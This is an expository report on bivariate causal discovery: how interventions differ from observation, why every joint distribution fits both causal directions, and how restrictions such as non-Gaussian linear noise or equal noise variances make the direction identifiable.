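# Telling cause from effect with two variables: when observational data identify the direction, and how to decide it

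## What is being asked of the data

Bivariate causal discovery, or the cause-effect problem, is the task of deciding which of two quantities influences the other from a list of paired measurements alone. It belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what happens to a system when somebody intervenes in it. Such questions are usually settled by a controlled experiment, but experiments can be too expensive, unethical or technically impossible (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014, *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*), leaving only observational data. Since the early 2000s researchers have shown that the direction can sometimes be recovered from just two variables, which many people had thought were too few, under assumptions about how all other influences enter the effect.

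The standard illustration is a scatter plot of 349 German weather stations, with altitude, from sea level to 2960 metres, on one axis and mean temperature from 1961 to 1990 on the other. Mooij and colleagues show readers the plot and ask which variable causes the other before saying what the variables are. Anyone who sees the labels knows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Without the labels, the reader has only the pattern of the points to go on.

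The downward slope does not help identify the direction, because it appears whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. The cloud of points is somewhat asymmetric, however. *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (2009), which uses a larger set of 675 German locations, notes that temperature falls almost linearly and that many points lie close to altitude zero, the minimum, and treats this crowding as important for finding the direction. Other asymmetries are clearly useless for this purpose. The copy of the station data in OpenML's *pair0001* (2022) has 348 rows with 263 different altitudes but only 60 different temperatures, presumably because temperatures were rounded to a tenth of a degree. An asymmetry therefore helps only if there is a reason to connect it with causation, which requires a definition of causation.

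### Seeing and setting

An intervention, written do(x), sets X to the value x from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. In this literature, "X causes Y" means that the distribution of Y after do(x) differs from its distribution after do(x′) for at least one pair of values x and x′.

For the weather stations, Mooij and colleagues imagine lifting a thermometer in a balloon at the same latitude and longitude, which would lower its reading. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, imagine changing the temperature instead, with a massive heating system around a city that warms it by a few degrees but leaves its altitude unchanged. Changing the altitude changes the temperature but not the reverse, so altitude is the cause.

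Setting a variable to a value is different from selecting cases that already have that value. Most weather stations with an unusually low mean temperature are on mountains, but cooling every station in Germany to that temperature would not change their altitudes. We can use a weather table only to answer questions about selecting stations, not about setting their temperature.

(The definition creaks for some variables. Nobody can set the age of a sea snail. Mooij and colleagues, who use age and shell length as one of their test pairs, accept waiting as a substitute: a snail left alone for a year gets longer, while surgery to lengthen a snail would not make it older. They are less comfortable with age and hourly wages, because the economy also changes while one waits.)

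### The model behind the points

A structural causal model is an equation with this kind of claim built in. For two variables it is

$$Y = F(X, E), \qquad E \text{ independent of } X.$$

Here E is the noise, meaning everything other than X that affects Y. At a weather station, that would include distance from the sea and whether the valley fills with fog. Mooij and colleagues show that these influences, however many there are, can be combined into a single E without changing the observations or the result of any intervention. They assume that X and Y are measured exactly, so E does not include measurement error.

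The equals sign in Y = F(X, E) works like an assignment in a computer program. X and E arise independently of each other, and F turns their values into a value of Y. Rearranging the equation to put X on the left may be valid algebra, but the result does not describe how X arises.

An example from Peters and colleagues shows exactly how seeing a value differs from setting it. Let $Y = 4X + E$, where X and E are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), each with mean 0 and variance 1. Without intervention, Y has mean 0 and variance 17. Setting X to 2 gives Y mean 8 and variance 1, and setting X to 3 moves the mean of Y to 12. Seeing and setting agree for the cause, because Y has the same distribution among untouched cases where X happens to be 2 as it does when somebody sets X to 2. They differ for the effect. Setting Y to any value overrides the equation and leaves X with mean 0 and variance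 1, but among untouched cases where Y happens to be 2, X has mean 8/17 and variance 1/17.

Observation without intervention can reveal only the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of all pairs of values (x, y). Two systems can have the same joint distribution and still respond differently to intervention. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) illustrates this with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Gene A influences the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Both genes predict the trait equally well in an undisturbed organism, but knocking out gene A diminishes the trait, while knocking out gene B does not affect it.

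The problem is therefore hard for two reasons, as Peters and colleagues stress. The first is the usual statistical one that a finite sample gives only an estimate of the joint distribution, which data from more stations would improve. The second would remain with any number of stations, because even the exact joint distribution may not determine the direction.

### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

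Two variables are independent if $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y)$ for all values, so that learning X does not change any probability for Y. They are uncorrelated if one has no linear tendency to rise or fall as the other increases. Independent variables with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, and nearly everything that follows relies on this fact.

Take A and B independent, each spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, so that the points (A, B) fill a square. Turn the square by 45 degrees and read off new coordinates:

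$$X = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad Y = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The points now fill a diamond whose corners are about 0.71 from the centre. The covariance of X and Y is half the variance of A minus half the variance of B, which is zero, so X and Y are uncorrelated, but they are not independent. When X is 0, Y can be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.71, but when X is 0.6, Y must lie within about 0.11 of zero. Peters and colleagues simulated 200 such points and tested them for correlation and independence. The correlation test gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if X and Y were uncorrelated) of 0.40, which is no evidence of correlation. The independence test gave a p-value of about 0.00000002, which is strong evidence that X and Y are dependent.

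There is one important exception. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation does imply independence, and the gap closes.

The gap matters because it affects the residuals. A residual is the observed value of the supposed effect minus the value predicted from the supposed cause. One of the stations is at 205 metres and has a mean temperature of 9.7 °C; if the prediction for that altitude were 8.5 °C, the residual would be 1.2 °C. Predicting altitude from temperature instead gives residuals in metres. In the example $Y = 4X + E$, the residual of Y is exactly the noise E. Predicting X from Y also gives a residual for every case, but that residual need not correspond to anything in the world.

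When a straight line with a constant term is fitted by least squares, the residuals always have zero correlation with the variable used for predicting. This is true of any data and in both directions, so checking the correlation cannot favour either direction. The residuals can still depend on that variable, however, and they can be *independent* of it in one direction but not the other.

Two quantities from information theory put numbers on this. Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous distribution is, by averaging the negative logarithm of its density:

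$$H(X) = -\int p(x) \log p(x)\, dx.$$

A variable spread evenly over an interval of width w has entropy log w. This can be negative, and it depends on the units: altitude has a larger entropy in metres than in kilometres. Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables,

$$I(X; Y) = \iint p(x, y) \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\, dx\, dy = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X, Y),$$

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise, and a change of units does not affect it.

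The square and the diamond show how entropy and mutual information are related. A and B each have width 1, so each has entropy 0, and so does the pair. Turning the square leaves the entropy of the pair at 0, but X and Y now each have entropy 0.153 (with natural logarithms). Their mutual information is therefore 0.307, although their correlation is still zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so its value for X and Y does not indicate a direction. But the mutual information between a supposed cause and the residual of its supposed effect has one value for each direction, and the two need not be equal.

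### Which explanations are on the table

That altitude and temperature are dependent does not yet mean that either causes the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle has it that when two variables are dependent, either one of them causes the other or some third variable causes both. Mooij and colleagues add feedback, where each causes the other, and selection, where the dependence comes from how somebody collected the cases. Interventions would separate most of these:

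| Explanation | Does setting X change Y? | Does setting Y change X? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Yes | No | X is altitude, Y is temperature |
| Y causes X | No | Yes | The same pair with the labels exchanged |
| Feedback | Yes | Yes | Global temperature and the extent of sea ice |
| Common cause | No | No | Breeding storks and human births, by country |
| Selection | No | No | Flat batteries and broken starters, in cars that will not start |

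The stork correlation is real, and an obvious common cause is land area, since big countries have more of both. The car example takes a little more thought. Among all cars, a flat battery and a broken starter presumably have nothing to do with each other. A mechanic, however, sees only cars that will not start. If the battery of such a car turns out to be fine, a broken starter becomes much more likely, and so in the mechanic's records the two faults are dependent. (There are also dependences that need no causal explanation at all. Peters and colleagues mention those that turn up because someone searched through a great many pairs, and those between two series that both just happen to grow over time.)

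The cause-effect problem covers only the top two rows. It assumes that X and Y are dependent, that there is no common cause, selection or feedback, and that the cases are independent draws from one joint distribution. The remaining question is whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Epidemiologists and economists often already know the direction and want to find out whether a common cause explains some or all of the dependence. Mooij and colleagues state explicitly that methods for finding the direction do not answer this question.

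The model needs these strong assumptions to justify taking E to be independent of X. Even the weather stations do not quite satisfy them. Germany's mountains are in the south, so latitude affects both altitude and temperature, and if latitude is part of E then E is not independent of X. Mooij and colleagues argue that this problem is limited. Being in the south should make the high places warmer, yet they are colder, so the direct effect of altitude must outweigh that of latitude. This is a good argument that altitude is a cause of temperature, but it does not show that the independence assumption holds. A later part of this report covers what happens to the methods when that assumption fails badly.

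### Why the usual methods need a third variable

The best-known methods of causal discovery use conditional independence, that is, which variables become independent when others are held fixed. The cars show how this can reveal a direction if we add a third variable, whether the car starts. Battery and starter are independent across all cars, but dependent among cars that will not start. If there are no hidden common causes and no accidental cancellations between influences, this pattern fits arrows running from battery and starter *into* starting. It does not fit a chain in which the battery affects starting and starting affects the starter, because battery and starter would then be dependent across all cars, but independent among cars that start and among cars that do not.

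With only two variables, there is no third variable to hold fixed, so the only independence one can test is between X and Y themselves. This test can't identify the direction, because X and Y are dependent whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The two directions belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) starts from the premise that, for ordinary independent samples of two variables, choosing between the directions requires either an intervention or a further assumption.

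A list of independences leaves out much of the joint distribution, however. It doesn't show at which altitudes the stations cluster, or whether temperatures vary as much around their average at 2000 metres as at 200. If the data contain any trace of the causal direction, it must be in details like these.

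## Why every joint distribution fits both directions

The joint distribution of X and Y cannot identify the causal direction on its own. For every joint distribution, a structural causal model from X to Y can produce it exactly, and so can one from Y to X. The proof is to build both models, which is easiest to follow with binary variables.

### Two models of one table

Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people X = 1 means that a person exercises and Y = 1 that the person sleeps well. (The survey is fictitious, but its direction is a fair question, since exercise may improve sleep and rested people may be likelier to exercise.)

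| | Sleeps badly (Y = 0) | Sleeps well (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exercise (X = 0) | 400 | 100 |
| Exercises (X = 1) | 200 | 300 |

Take the proportions 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as exact probabilities, so that sampling error plays no part. Every joint distribution factorises in two ways,

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues (2016), in *Entropic Causal Inference*, give this as the reason why the two directions are statistically indistinguishable. Along the rows of the table, half of the people exercise, and 60% of them sleep well, against 20% of the others. Down the columns, 40% of the people sleep well, and three quarters of them exercise, against one third of the bad sleepers.

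These are only probabilities so far. A structural causal model also needs an equation and an independent noise, and both are easy to supply. Give every person a number E, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of whether the person exercises, and let

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X = 0 \text{ and } E > 0.8, \\ 1 & \text{if } X = 1 \text{ and } E > 0.4, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

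With X = 1 for half of the people, this equation reproduces all four cells. For the reverse model, let Y = 1 for 40% of the people, give everyone a uniform number E′ independent of Y, and let

$$X = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Y = 0 \text{ and } E' > 2/3, \\ 1 & \text{if } Y = 1 \text{ and } E' > 1/4, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cell for people who exercise and sleep well is now 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, and this and the other three cells are all correct.

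Both models are plausible descriptions of how people behave. In the forward model, 40% of the population sleep badly whatever they do, 20% sleep well whatever they do, and 40% sleep well only if they exercise. In the reverse model, a quarter never exercise, a third always do, and five twelfths exercise only if they sleep well. But which model is true would matter a great deal to a health ministry. If it could make everybody exercise, the share of good sleepers would rise from 40% to 60% under the forward model and stay at 40% under the reverse one.

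Even if we know the direction, we can't work out the equation from the table. Suppose instead that 60% of people sleep well only if they exercise, 20% sleep well only if they don't exercise, and 20% always sleep badly. The table and the effect of making everybody exercise are the same as before, but exercise now makes 20% of people sleep badly. Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore try to recover only the direction, not the function or the noise.

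### The same construction for continuous variables

For the weather stations, the thresholds give way to a curve. Let

$$F_{Y \mid x}(y) = P(Y \le y \mid X = x)$$

be the conditional distribution function of Y: the proportion of stations at altitude x whose mean temperature is y or lower. (The subscript distinguishes it from the F in Y = F(X, E), which is the function in the causal model.) Assume for the moment that it rises continuously and strictly from 0 to 1 over the temperatures that occur at that altitude.

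Now define the noise by putting each station's own altitude and temperature into this function:

$$E = F_{Y \mid X}(Y).$$

This is the station's temperature rank among stations at the same altitude. A value of 0.9 means that the station is warmer than 90% of them. For any u between 0 and 1,

$$P(E \le u \mid X = x) = P\big(Y \le F^{-1}_{Y \mid x}(u) \mid X = x\big) = F_{Y \mid x}\big(F^{-1}_{Y \mid x}(u)\big) = u.$$

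The result does not contain x, so E is uniform between 0 and 1 at every altitude, and therefore independent of X. For example, a tenth of the stations at any altitude must be in the warmest tenth for that altitude.

The last step is to undo the ranking. Given an altitude and a rank, the inverse function returns the temperature,

$$Y = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X}(E) = F(X, E),$$

and this is a structural causal model from X to Y. This is also how Mooij and colleagues obtain their single noise variable.

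None of these steps used the fact that altitude is the cause. Exchange the roles, and

$$E' = F_{X \mid Y}(X), \qquad X = F^{-1}_{X \mid Y}(E')$$

is a structural causal model from temperature to altitude. Here E′ is a station's altitude rank among stations with the same mean temperature. A computer could use this model to print a fake table of stations by drawing a temperature from the distribution of temperatures, drawing a rank, and looking up the altitude. As physics this is absurd, because it has the cold pushing up the mountains. But the fake table would have the same joint distribution as the real one, and no statistical test could tell them apart.

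If Y is discrete, or has positive probability at a single value, its conditional distribution function jumps, and a value of Y at a jump no longer has one definite rank. The construction still works if we draw a uniform E independently of X and define the inverse at e as the smallest y for which $F_{Y \mid x}(y) \ge e$. Among people who do not exercise, the function jumps to 0.8 at Y = 0 and to 1 at Y = 1, which recovers the threshold of 0.8 in the sleep model. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDFM*, therefore state the theorem for any two random variables, without conditions on their distribution. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2012), in *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models*, credit Darmois (1951) with the result that, for any pair of variables, one can be written as a function of the other and independent noise.

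### A Gaussian pair, and what an experiment adds

The functions that come out of this construction can be complicated. In one famous case, though, the reverse model is as simple as the forward one. Let X and E be independent and standard normal (Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), and let

$$Y = X + E.$$

Y then has variance 2 and covariance 1 with X, so the least-squares line for predicting X from Y has slope 1/2. The residual is

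$$E' = X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - E),$$

with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Its covariance with Y is half the variance of X minus half the variance of E, which is zero. Since E′ and Y are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, and

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + E'$$

is a proper reverse model. One can also check the densities directly. Apart from a factor of −1/2, the exponent of the joint density is the left side of the following identity in the forward model and the right side in the reverse model:

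$$x^2 + (y - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + 2\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}y\right)^2.$$

The same holds for any slope and variances. For Y = bX + E with Gaussian X and E, Mooij and colleagues give the slope of the reverse model as $b\,\mathrm{Var}(X) / (b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(E))$.

The differences between the slopes (1 and 1/2) and between the noise variances (again 1 and 1/2) depend on the units, so they don't reveal the direction. When each variable is measured in multiples of its own standard deviation, the slope is about 0.71 both ways. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that, for standardised Gaussian variables, the two regressions also explain the same share of the variance and have the same likelihood. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* describes the linear Gaussian case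 as atypical because it leaves no trace of the direction, but notes that work on pairs of variables traditionally concentrated on linear Gaussian relations and on discrete variables. That history may be part of why so many people thought two variables were too few to identify the direction.

The two Gaussian models give identical answers about cases that nobody has touched. They part ways only when somebody sets a variable:

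| | If Y = X + E is the true model | If X = Y/2 + E′ is the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Y among untouched cases with X = 2 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 1 |
| Y after do(X = 2) | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| X among untouched cases with Y = 2 | mean 1, variance 1/2 | mean 1, variance 1/2 |
| X after do(Y = 2) | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1/2 |

Setting an effect does not change its cause, so under the reverse model, do(X = 2) leaves Y unchanged. Mooij and colleagues call two models with the same joint distribution "observationally equivalent", and reserve "interventionally equivalent" for models that also give the same distribution under every intervention.

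More observations do not help, because the two models assign the same density to every pair of values. The ratio of their likelihoods is therefore exactly 1 for a sample of any size. A small experiment, however, can distinguish the models. If an experimenter sets X to 2 in ten cases and averages the ten values of Y, the average has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.32 under the forward model, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.45 under the reverse model. Choosing the forward model whenever the average exceeds 1.17, and the reverse model otherwise, gives the wrong answer less than once in 200 times, whichever model is true.

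### Identifiability within a model class

If any model is allowed, every joint distribution fits both directions, so identifying the direction without an experiment requires ruling out most of the models that the construction supplies. A model class is the set of equations and noise distributions that one is willing to assume. A direction is identifiable within a class if the joint distribution fits the class in that direction only.

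Hyvärinen and colleagues call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin: a computer draws a Gaussian number and reports heads if it is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, so no number of tosses will distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. They stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. For cause and effect, the parameter is the direction of the arrow, and a better algorithm cannot recover it if both directions fit.

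In a noisy communication channel, restricting the class of models breaks the symmetry. X is the bit sent, 0 or 1, and Y is the bit that arrives. The class consists of channels that flip zeros and ones at the same rate, so the flips are independent of the bit sent. If the rate is 10% and someone sends 800 ones and 200 zeros, then 720 ones and 180 zeros arrive intact, 80 ones turn into zeros, and 20 zeros turn into ones. In the reverse direction, from Y to X, 20 of the 740 ones that arrived started as zeros, a flip rate of 2.7%, and 80 of the 260 zeros that arrived started as ones, a flip rate of 31%. The rates differ, so the flips depend on Y and the class does not fit in reverse. The reverse model from the construction still exists, but it is outside the class because it needs two flip rates.

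Even this class fits both directions if the sender uses zeros and ones equally often, because then 10% of the bits that arrive as ones and 10% of those that arrive as zeros are wrong.

Why should the reverse model usually fall outside? By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)},$$

so the reverse conditional distribution mixes the mechanism with the distribution of the cause. A simple rule for producing Y from X generally becomes a messier rule for producing X from Y. Counting gives a rough idea of how much messier. If there were ten possible distributions for the cause and ten possible mechanisms, they would combine into a hundred joint distributions. These would usually have a hundred different distributions of the effect and a hundred different reverse mechanisms, and most of those could not be on the original lists of ten.

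For continuous variables, the usual restrictions concern how the noise enters, such as a straight line with non-Gaussian noise or a curve with additive noise. *Identifiability of causal graphs under nonadditive conditionally parametric causal models* (2023) requires the effect's inverse conditional distribution function to come from a short list of families, and lets the cause change only the parameters. If the Gaussian family were the only one on the list, a model from temperature to altitude would require altitudes to have a Gaussian distribution among the stations at each temperature.

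Kocaoglu and colleagues leave the function free and restrict the number of noise states instead. For two variables with n values each, they prove that noise with at most n(n − 1) + 1 states is always enough to fit the joint distribution. They also prove that if the true noise has fewer than n(n − 1) states, the noise in the wrong direction almost always needs at least n(n − 1), provided that the probabilities of the cause and the noise are picked at random and the function is not degenerate. With ten values each, the true noise can therefore have up to 89 states. With two values each, it can have only one state, which means no noise at all, so the result doesn't help with the sleep table.

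Some restrictions identify the direction even in the Gaussian example. One is that the cause and the noise have equal variances. The forward model, Y = X + E, satisfies this because both variances are 1, while the reverse model has a cause variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1/2. Mooij and colleagues cite a proof that this assumption identifies the direction for linear Gaussian models in general. But the variances must be equal in the units used to record the data. If we record Y in units twice as large, both variances in the reverse model are 1/2, while the forward model has a cause variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1/4, so the same data give the opposite answer.

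The conclusion in that example depends heavily on the class being right. The channel's table is also consistent with Y causing X with flip rates of 2.7% and 31%. This is hard to believe because those two rates and the 74% share of ones in Y would have to be tuned so that the flip rates from X to Y come out exactly equal. Mooij and colleagues reason similarly about additive noise. They argue that a fit only in the wrong direction would require a special combination of cause and mechanism, and so is unlikely. They acknowledge that this is an empirical assumption, not a rigorous statement, and they don't quantify how unlikely such a fit is.

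### The price of a larger class

The assumptions of the channel class can't be relaxed much before both directions fit every table. The sleep table does not fit the class in either direction, because the flip rate differs between the two values of the cause. The rates are 20% and 40% from exercise to sleep, and 33% and 25% from sleep to exercise. The class has only two adjustable numbers, the share of ones and the flip rate, while a table of four probabilities that add up to 1 has three. Allowing a separate flip rate for each value of the cause gives the class a third adjustable number, and it then fits the sleep table, and every other table, in both directions.

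*Causal discovery and inference* gives a similar account of discrete data. Under mild conditions, the direction is easy to see when the exact kind of mechanism is known, but it is hard to recover otherwise, especially when the variables have few values. Assuming too narrow a class of mechanisms may also give misleading results, if the class cannot approximate the true mechanism.

Enlarging a class never removes a distribution that already fits both ways, and it may add new ones. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, look for a class that is general enough to approximate real mechanisms but still identifiable. Their class includes the additive noise models as a special case, and it fits both ways in five kinds of situation, including the linear Gaussian pair. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian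 Model Selection*, describe the extreme case, where the forward and reverse classes contain exactly the same joint distributions, so maximum likelihood always ends in a tie. They accept such flexible classes and replace the hard restrictions with priors, but give up a guaranteed answer.

Training a neural network on the problem still requires choosing a class of mechanisms. Qiao and colleagues train one on a large variety of simulated causal systems, so a user can give it a table without naming a mechanism, but the choice of simulations restricts the mechanisms. Their guarantee that the method finds the right graph holds only if no other graph, combined with a mechanism from the assumed range, can reproduce the true distribution.

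## Assuming a linear relation

The simplest restriction in common use is a straight line with independent noise added to it:

$$Y = bX + E, \qquad b \neq 0, \qquad E \text{ independent of } X.$$

If b were 0, X and Y would be independent, and there would be no direction to find. The Gaussian pair Y = X + E fits this class in both directions, and only Gaussian pairs do. If at least one of X and E is not Gaussian, no linear model from Y to X has noise that is independent of Y, so the direction is identifiable.

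Kano and Shimizu stated this result in 2003. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) showed how to estimate a whole network of such equations and named the class LiNGAM. LiNGAM requires every source of variation to be non-Gaussian, a stronger condition than is necessary for two variables. Peters and colleagues, in their paper on functional models, exclude only the case where X and E are both Gaussian, apart from degenerate cases such as b = 0. Zhang and Hyvärinen recount in *Nonlinear Functional Causal Models for Distinguishing Cause from Effect* (2016) that Dodge and Rousson studied non-Gaussian causes in 2000 and 2001, and that Wiedermann and Hagmann discussed Gaussian causes with non-Gaussian noise in 2015.

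### Why only Gaussian pairs fit both ways

The proof rests on a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich found separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Sums that share variables are usually dependent, and the weights can cancel that dependence completely only if the shared variables are Gaussian.

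Now suppose that a reverse model X = cY + E′ exists, with E′ independent of Y. Substituting the forward model gives

$$Y = bX + E, \qquad E' = X - cY = (1 - bc)X - cE.$$

Both are weighted sums of the independent variables X and E. To apply the theorem, we need to know that none of the weights is zero. Since E′ is uncorrelated with Y, c has to be the least-squares slope, and therefore

$$bc = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(E)},$$

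which lies strictly between 0 and 1 if both variances are finite and positive. So neither c nor 1 − bc is zero, and the theorem makes both X and E Gaussian.

For smooth densities that are positive everywhere, one can see why the theorem holds by adapting a proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of variables. Solving the two equations above for X and E gives the joint log density of Y and E′:

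$$\log p(y, e') = \log p_X(cy + e') + \log p_E\big((1 - bc)y - be'\big).$$

If Y and E′ are independent, the left side is a function of y plus a function of e′. Differentiating once with respect to y and once with respect to e′ then gives zero, and so

$$c\,(\log p_X)''(x) = b(1 - bc)\,(\log p_E)''(e)$$

for all x and e. We can change x without changing e, so each side has to be constant. Each log density is therefore a parabola, and the only densities whose logarithms are parabolas are Gaussian.

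This rules out a *linear* reverse model. A few linear models do have a nonlinear one, which matters once the class includes curves.

### Two uniform variables

Let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + E. The points (X, Y) fill a parallelogram with corners at (−1, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 0). Every vertical slice through it has length 2, because the noise E has the same range at every value of the cause X. Horizontal slices vary in length, from 2 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 1, and shrink to nothing at the top and bottom corners.

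The regression shows the same thing numerically. X and E each have variance 1/3, so Y has variance 2/3. As with the Gaussian pair, the least-squares line for predicting X from Y has slope 1/2, and its residual, R = (X − E)/2, is uncorrelated with Y. But R is not independent of Y, because its range depends on Y. Given Y = y, R is uniform between −(1 − |y|/2) and 1 − |y|/2. At y = 0 it can be anywhere from −1 to 1, at y = 1.5 it must be between −1/4 and 1/4, and at y = 2 it is exactly zero, because Y can only reach 2 if X and E are both 1.

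Since the residual is small when Y is far from zero, the squares of the two should be negatively correlated. Multiplying Y by R gives (X² − E²)/2, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2R^2] = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X^2 - E^2)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = \tfrac{2}{45},$$

where 1/5 is the fourth moment of X (the mean of X⁴) and 1/9 is its squared variance. The means of Y² and R² are 2/3 and 1/6, with product 1/9, and so

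$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y^2, R^2) = \tfrac{2}{45} - \tfrac{1}{9} = -\tfrac{1}{15}.$$

In the forward direction the corresponding covariance, between X² and E², is zero.

The calculation hardly depends on the uniform distribution. If X and E have any common distribution with mean 0, variance v and fourth moment m, the same steps give

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y^2, R^2) = \frac{m - v^2}{2} - v^2 = \frac{m - 3v^2}{2}.$$

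A Gaussian variable has m = 3v², so the covariance is zero, as it must be. Distributions with heavier tails usually have a larger fourth moment, in which case the covariance changes sign and large values of Y come with large residuals. Zhang and Hyvärinen plot an example with Y = 2X + E. They make X and E heavy-tailed by squaring Gaussian numbers and keeping their signs. The scatter plot has a thin arm along the axis of the effect, because the noise is occasionally very large while the cause is near zero.

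The covariance of the squares can be zero even when R and Y are dependent. Let X and E each be 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Then v = 1 and m = 3, just as for a standard Gaussian, and the covariance is zero. But R must be 0 when Y = 2√3, and either √3/2 or −√3/2 when Y = √3. So R still depends on Y, as the theorem requires, but a method that used only the covariance of the squares would not detect it.

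### Recovering the arrow from a sample

Shimizu and colleagues find the direction with independent component analysis, a technique for recovering independent sources from recordings that mix them. With means subtracted, the two sources here are X itself and E = Y − bX, or in matrix form

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ E \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -b & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

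The algorithm looks for the combinations of X and Y that are furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, loosely speaking, adding independent variables brings the result closer to a Gaussian, so the least Gaussian combinations are the unmixed sources. The uniform example fits this, because the excess kurtosis m/v² − 3, a common measure of departure from the Gaussian, is −1.2 for X and E but only −0.6 for Y and R.

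The analysis returns the rows of the matrix in no particular order and on an arbitrary scale. Only one order leaves no zero on the diagonal, and it assigns each source to its own variable. After we divide each row by its diagonal entry, the remaining zero shows the direction. If it is in the row for X, then X does not depend on Y, and X is the cause. With real data no entry is exactly zero, so the algorithm picks the order that minimises the sum of 1/|diagonal entry|. Shimizu and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck and give different estimates from different starting points, though in their experience it is usually stable when the model holds.

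If the joint distribution were known exactly, any departure from the Gaussian, however slight, would be enough to identify the direction, but a slight departure is easy to miss in a sample. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated networks of 50 variables with 1,000 observations each and gradually made the noise more Gaussian. DirectLiNGAM, a later version of the method that looks for residuals independent of the supposed cause, performed worse as the noise became more Gaussian and failed when it was close to Gaussian. Kugler and colleagues know of no theory that relates the degree of non-Gaussianity to the sample size the method needs.

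In the example above, if X and E have the same distribution, with excess kurtosis k, the correlation between Y² and R² is k/(k + 4). For uniform variables this is −3/7, or about −0.43. If Y and R were independent, the correlation in a sample of n pairs would typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs, so 100 pairs are enough to make the dependence quite clear. With k = −0.1 the correlation is only −0.026, and equally clear evidence would take about 28,000 pairs. The numbers will differ for other measures of dependence, but a few hundred pairs of nearly Gaussian data are unlikely to be enough to identify the causal direction this way.

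Even a large sample cannot confirm the model. Shimizu and colleagues recommend testing its fit because this can expose clear violations, but they say only controlled experiments can verify a causal model.

### Equal variances in place of non-Gaussian noise

As we saw with the Gaussian pair, assuming that X and E have equal variances can take the place of non-Gaussian noise. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved the general result, for linear Gaussian networks whose noise terms all have the same variance. For two variables the proof is short. Call the common variance σ². Then

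$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = b^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 > \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(X),$$

so the effect always has the larger variance. A reverse model of the same class would make X the effect and require Var(X) > Var(Y), which is a contradiction. The cause is simply the variable that varies less. It would also be enough to know the ratio of the two variances in advance, without knowing the variances themselves.

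Peters and Bühlmann consider the equal-variance assumption natural for variables from a similar domain, but their own data give it limited support. On seven sets of gene-activity measurements, they compared the best equal-variance network they could find with the best unrestricted Gaussian one, using a score that penalises extra arrows. The equal-variance network scored better on two of the seven.

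They also tested the method on simulated networks of ten variables with unequal noise variances, drawn at random from between 1 − a and 1 + a. Performance declined only gradually as a rose, and even at a = 0.9 the method did no worse than the PC algorithm, a standard method based on conditional independence. This is encouraging if the variances differ by chance around a common value, but less so if they differ because one variable is recorded in grams and the other in kilograms.

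The assumption's main weakness is that it depends on the units of measurement. As we saw, recording Y in units twice as large reverses the answer for the Gaussian pair Y = X + E. The reverse model then satisfies the assumption exactly, so no amount of data would be evidence against it.

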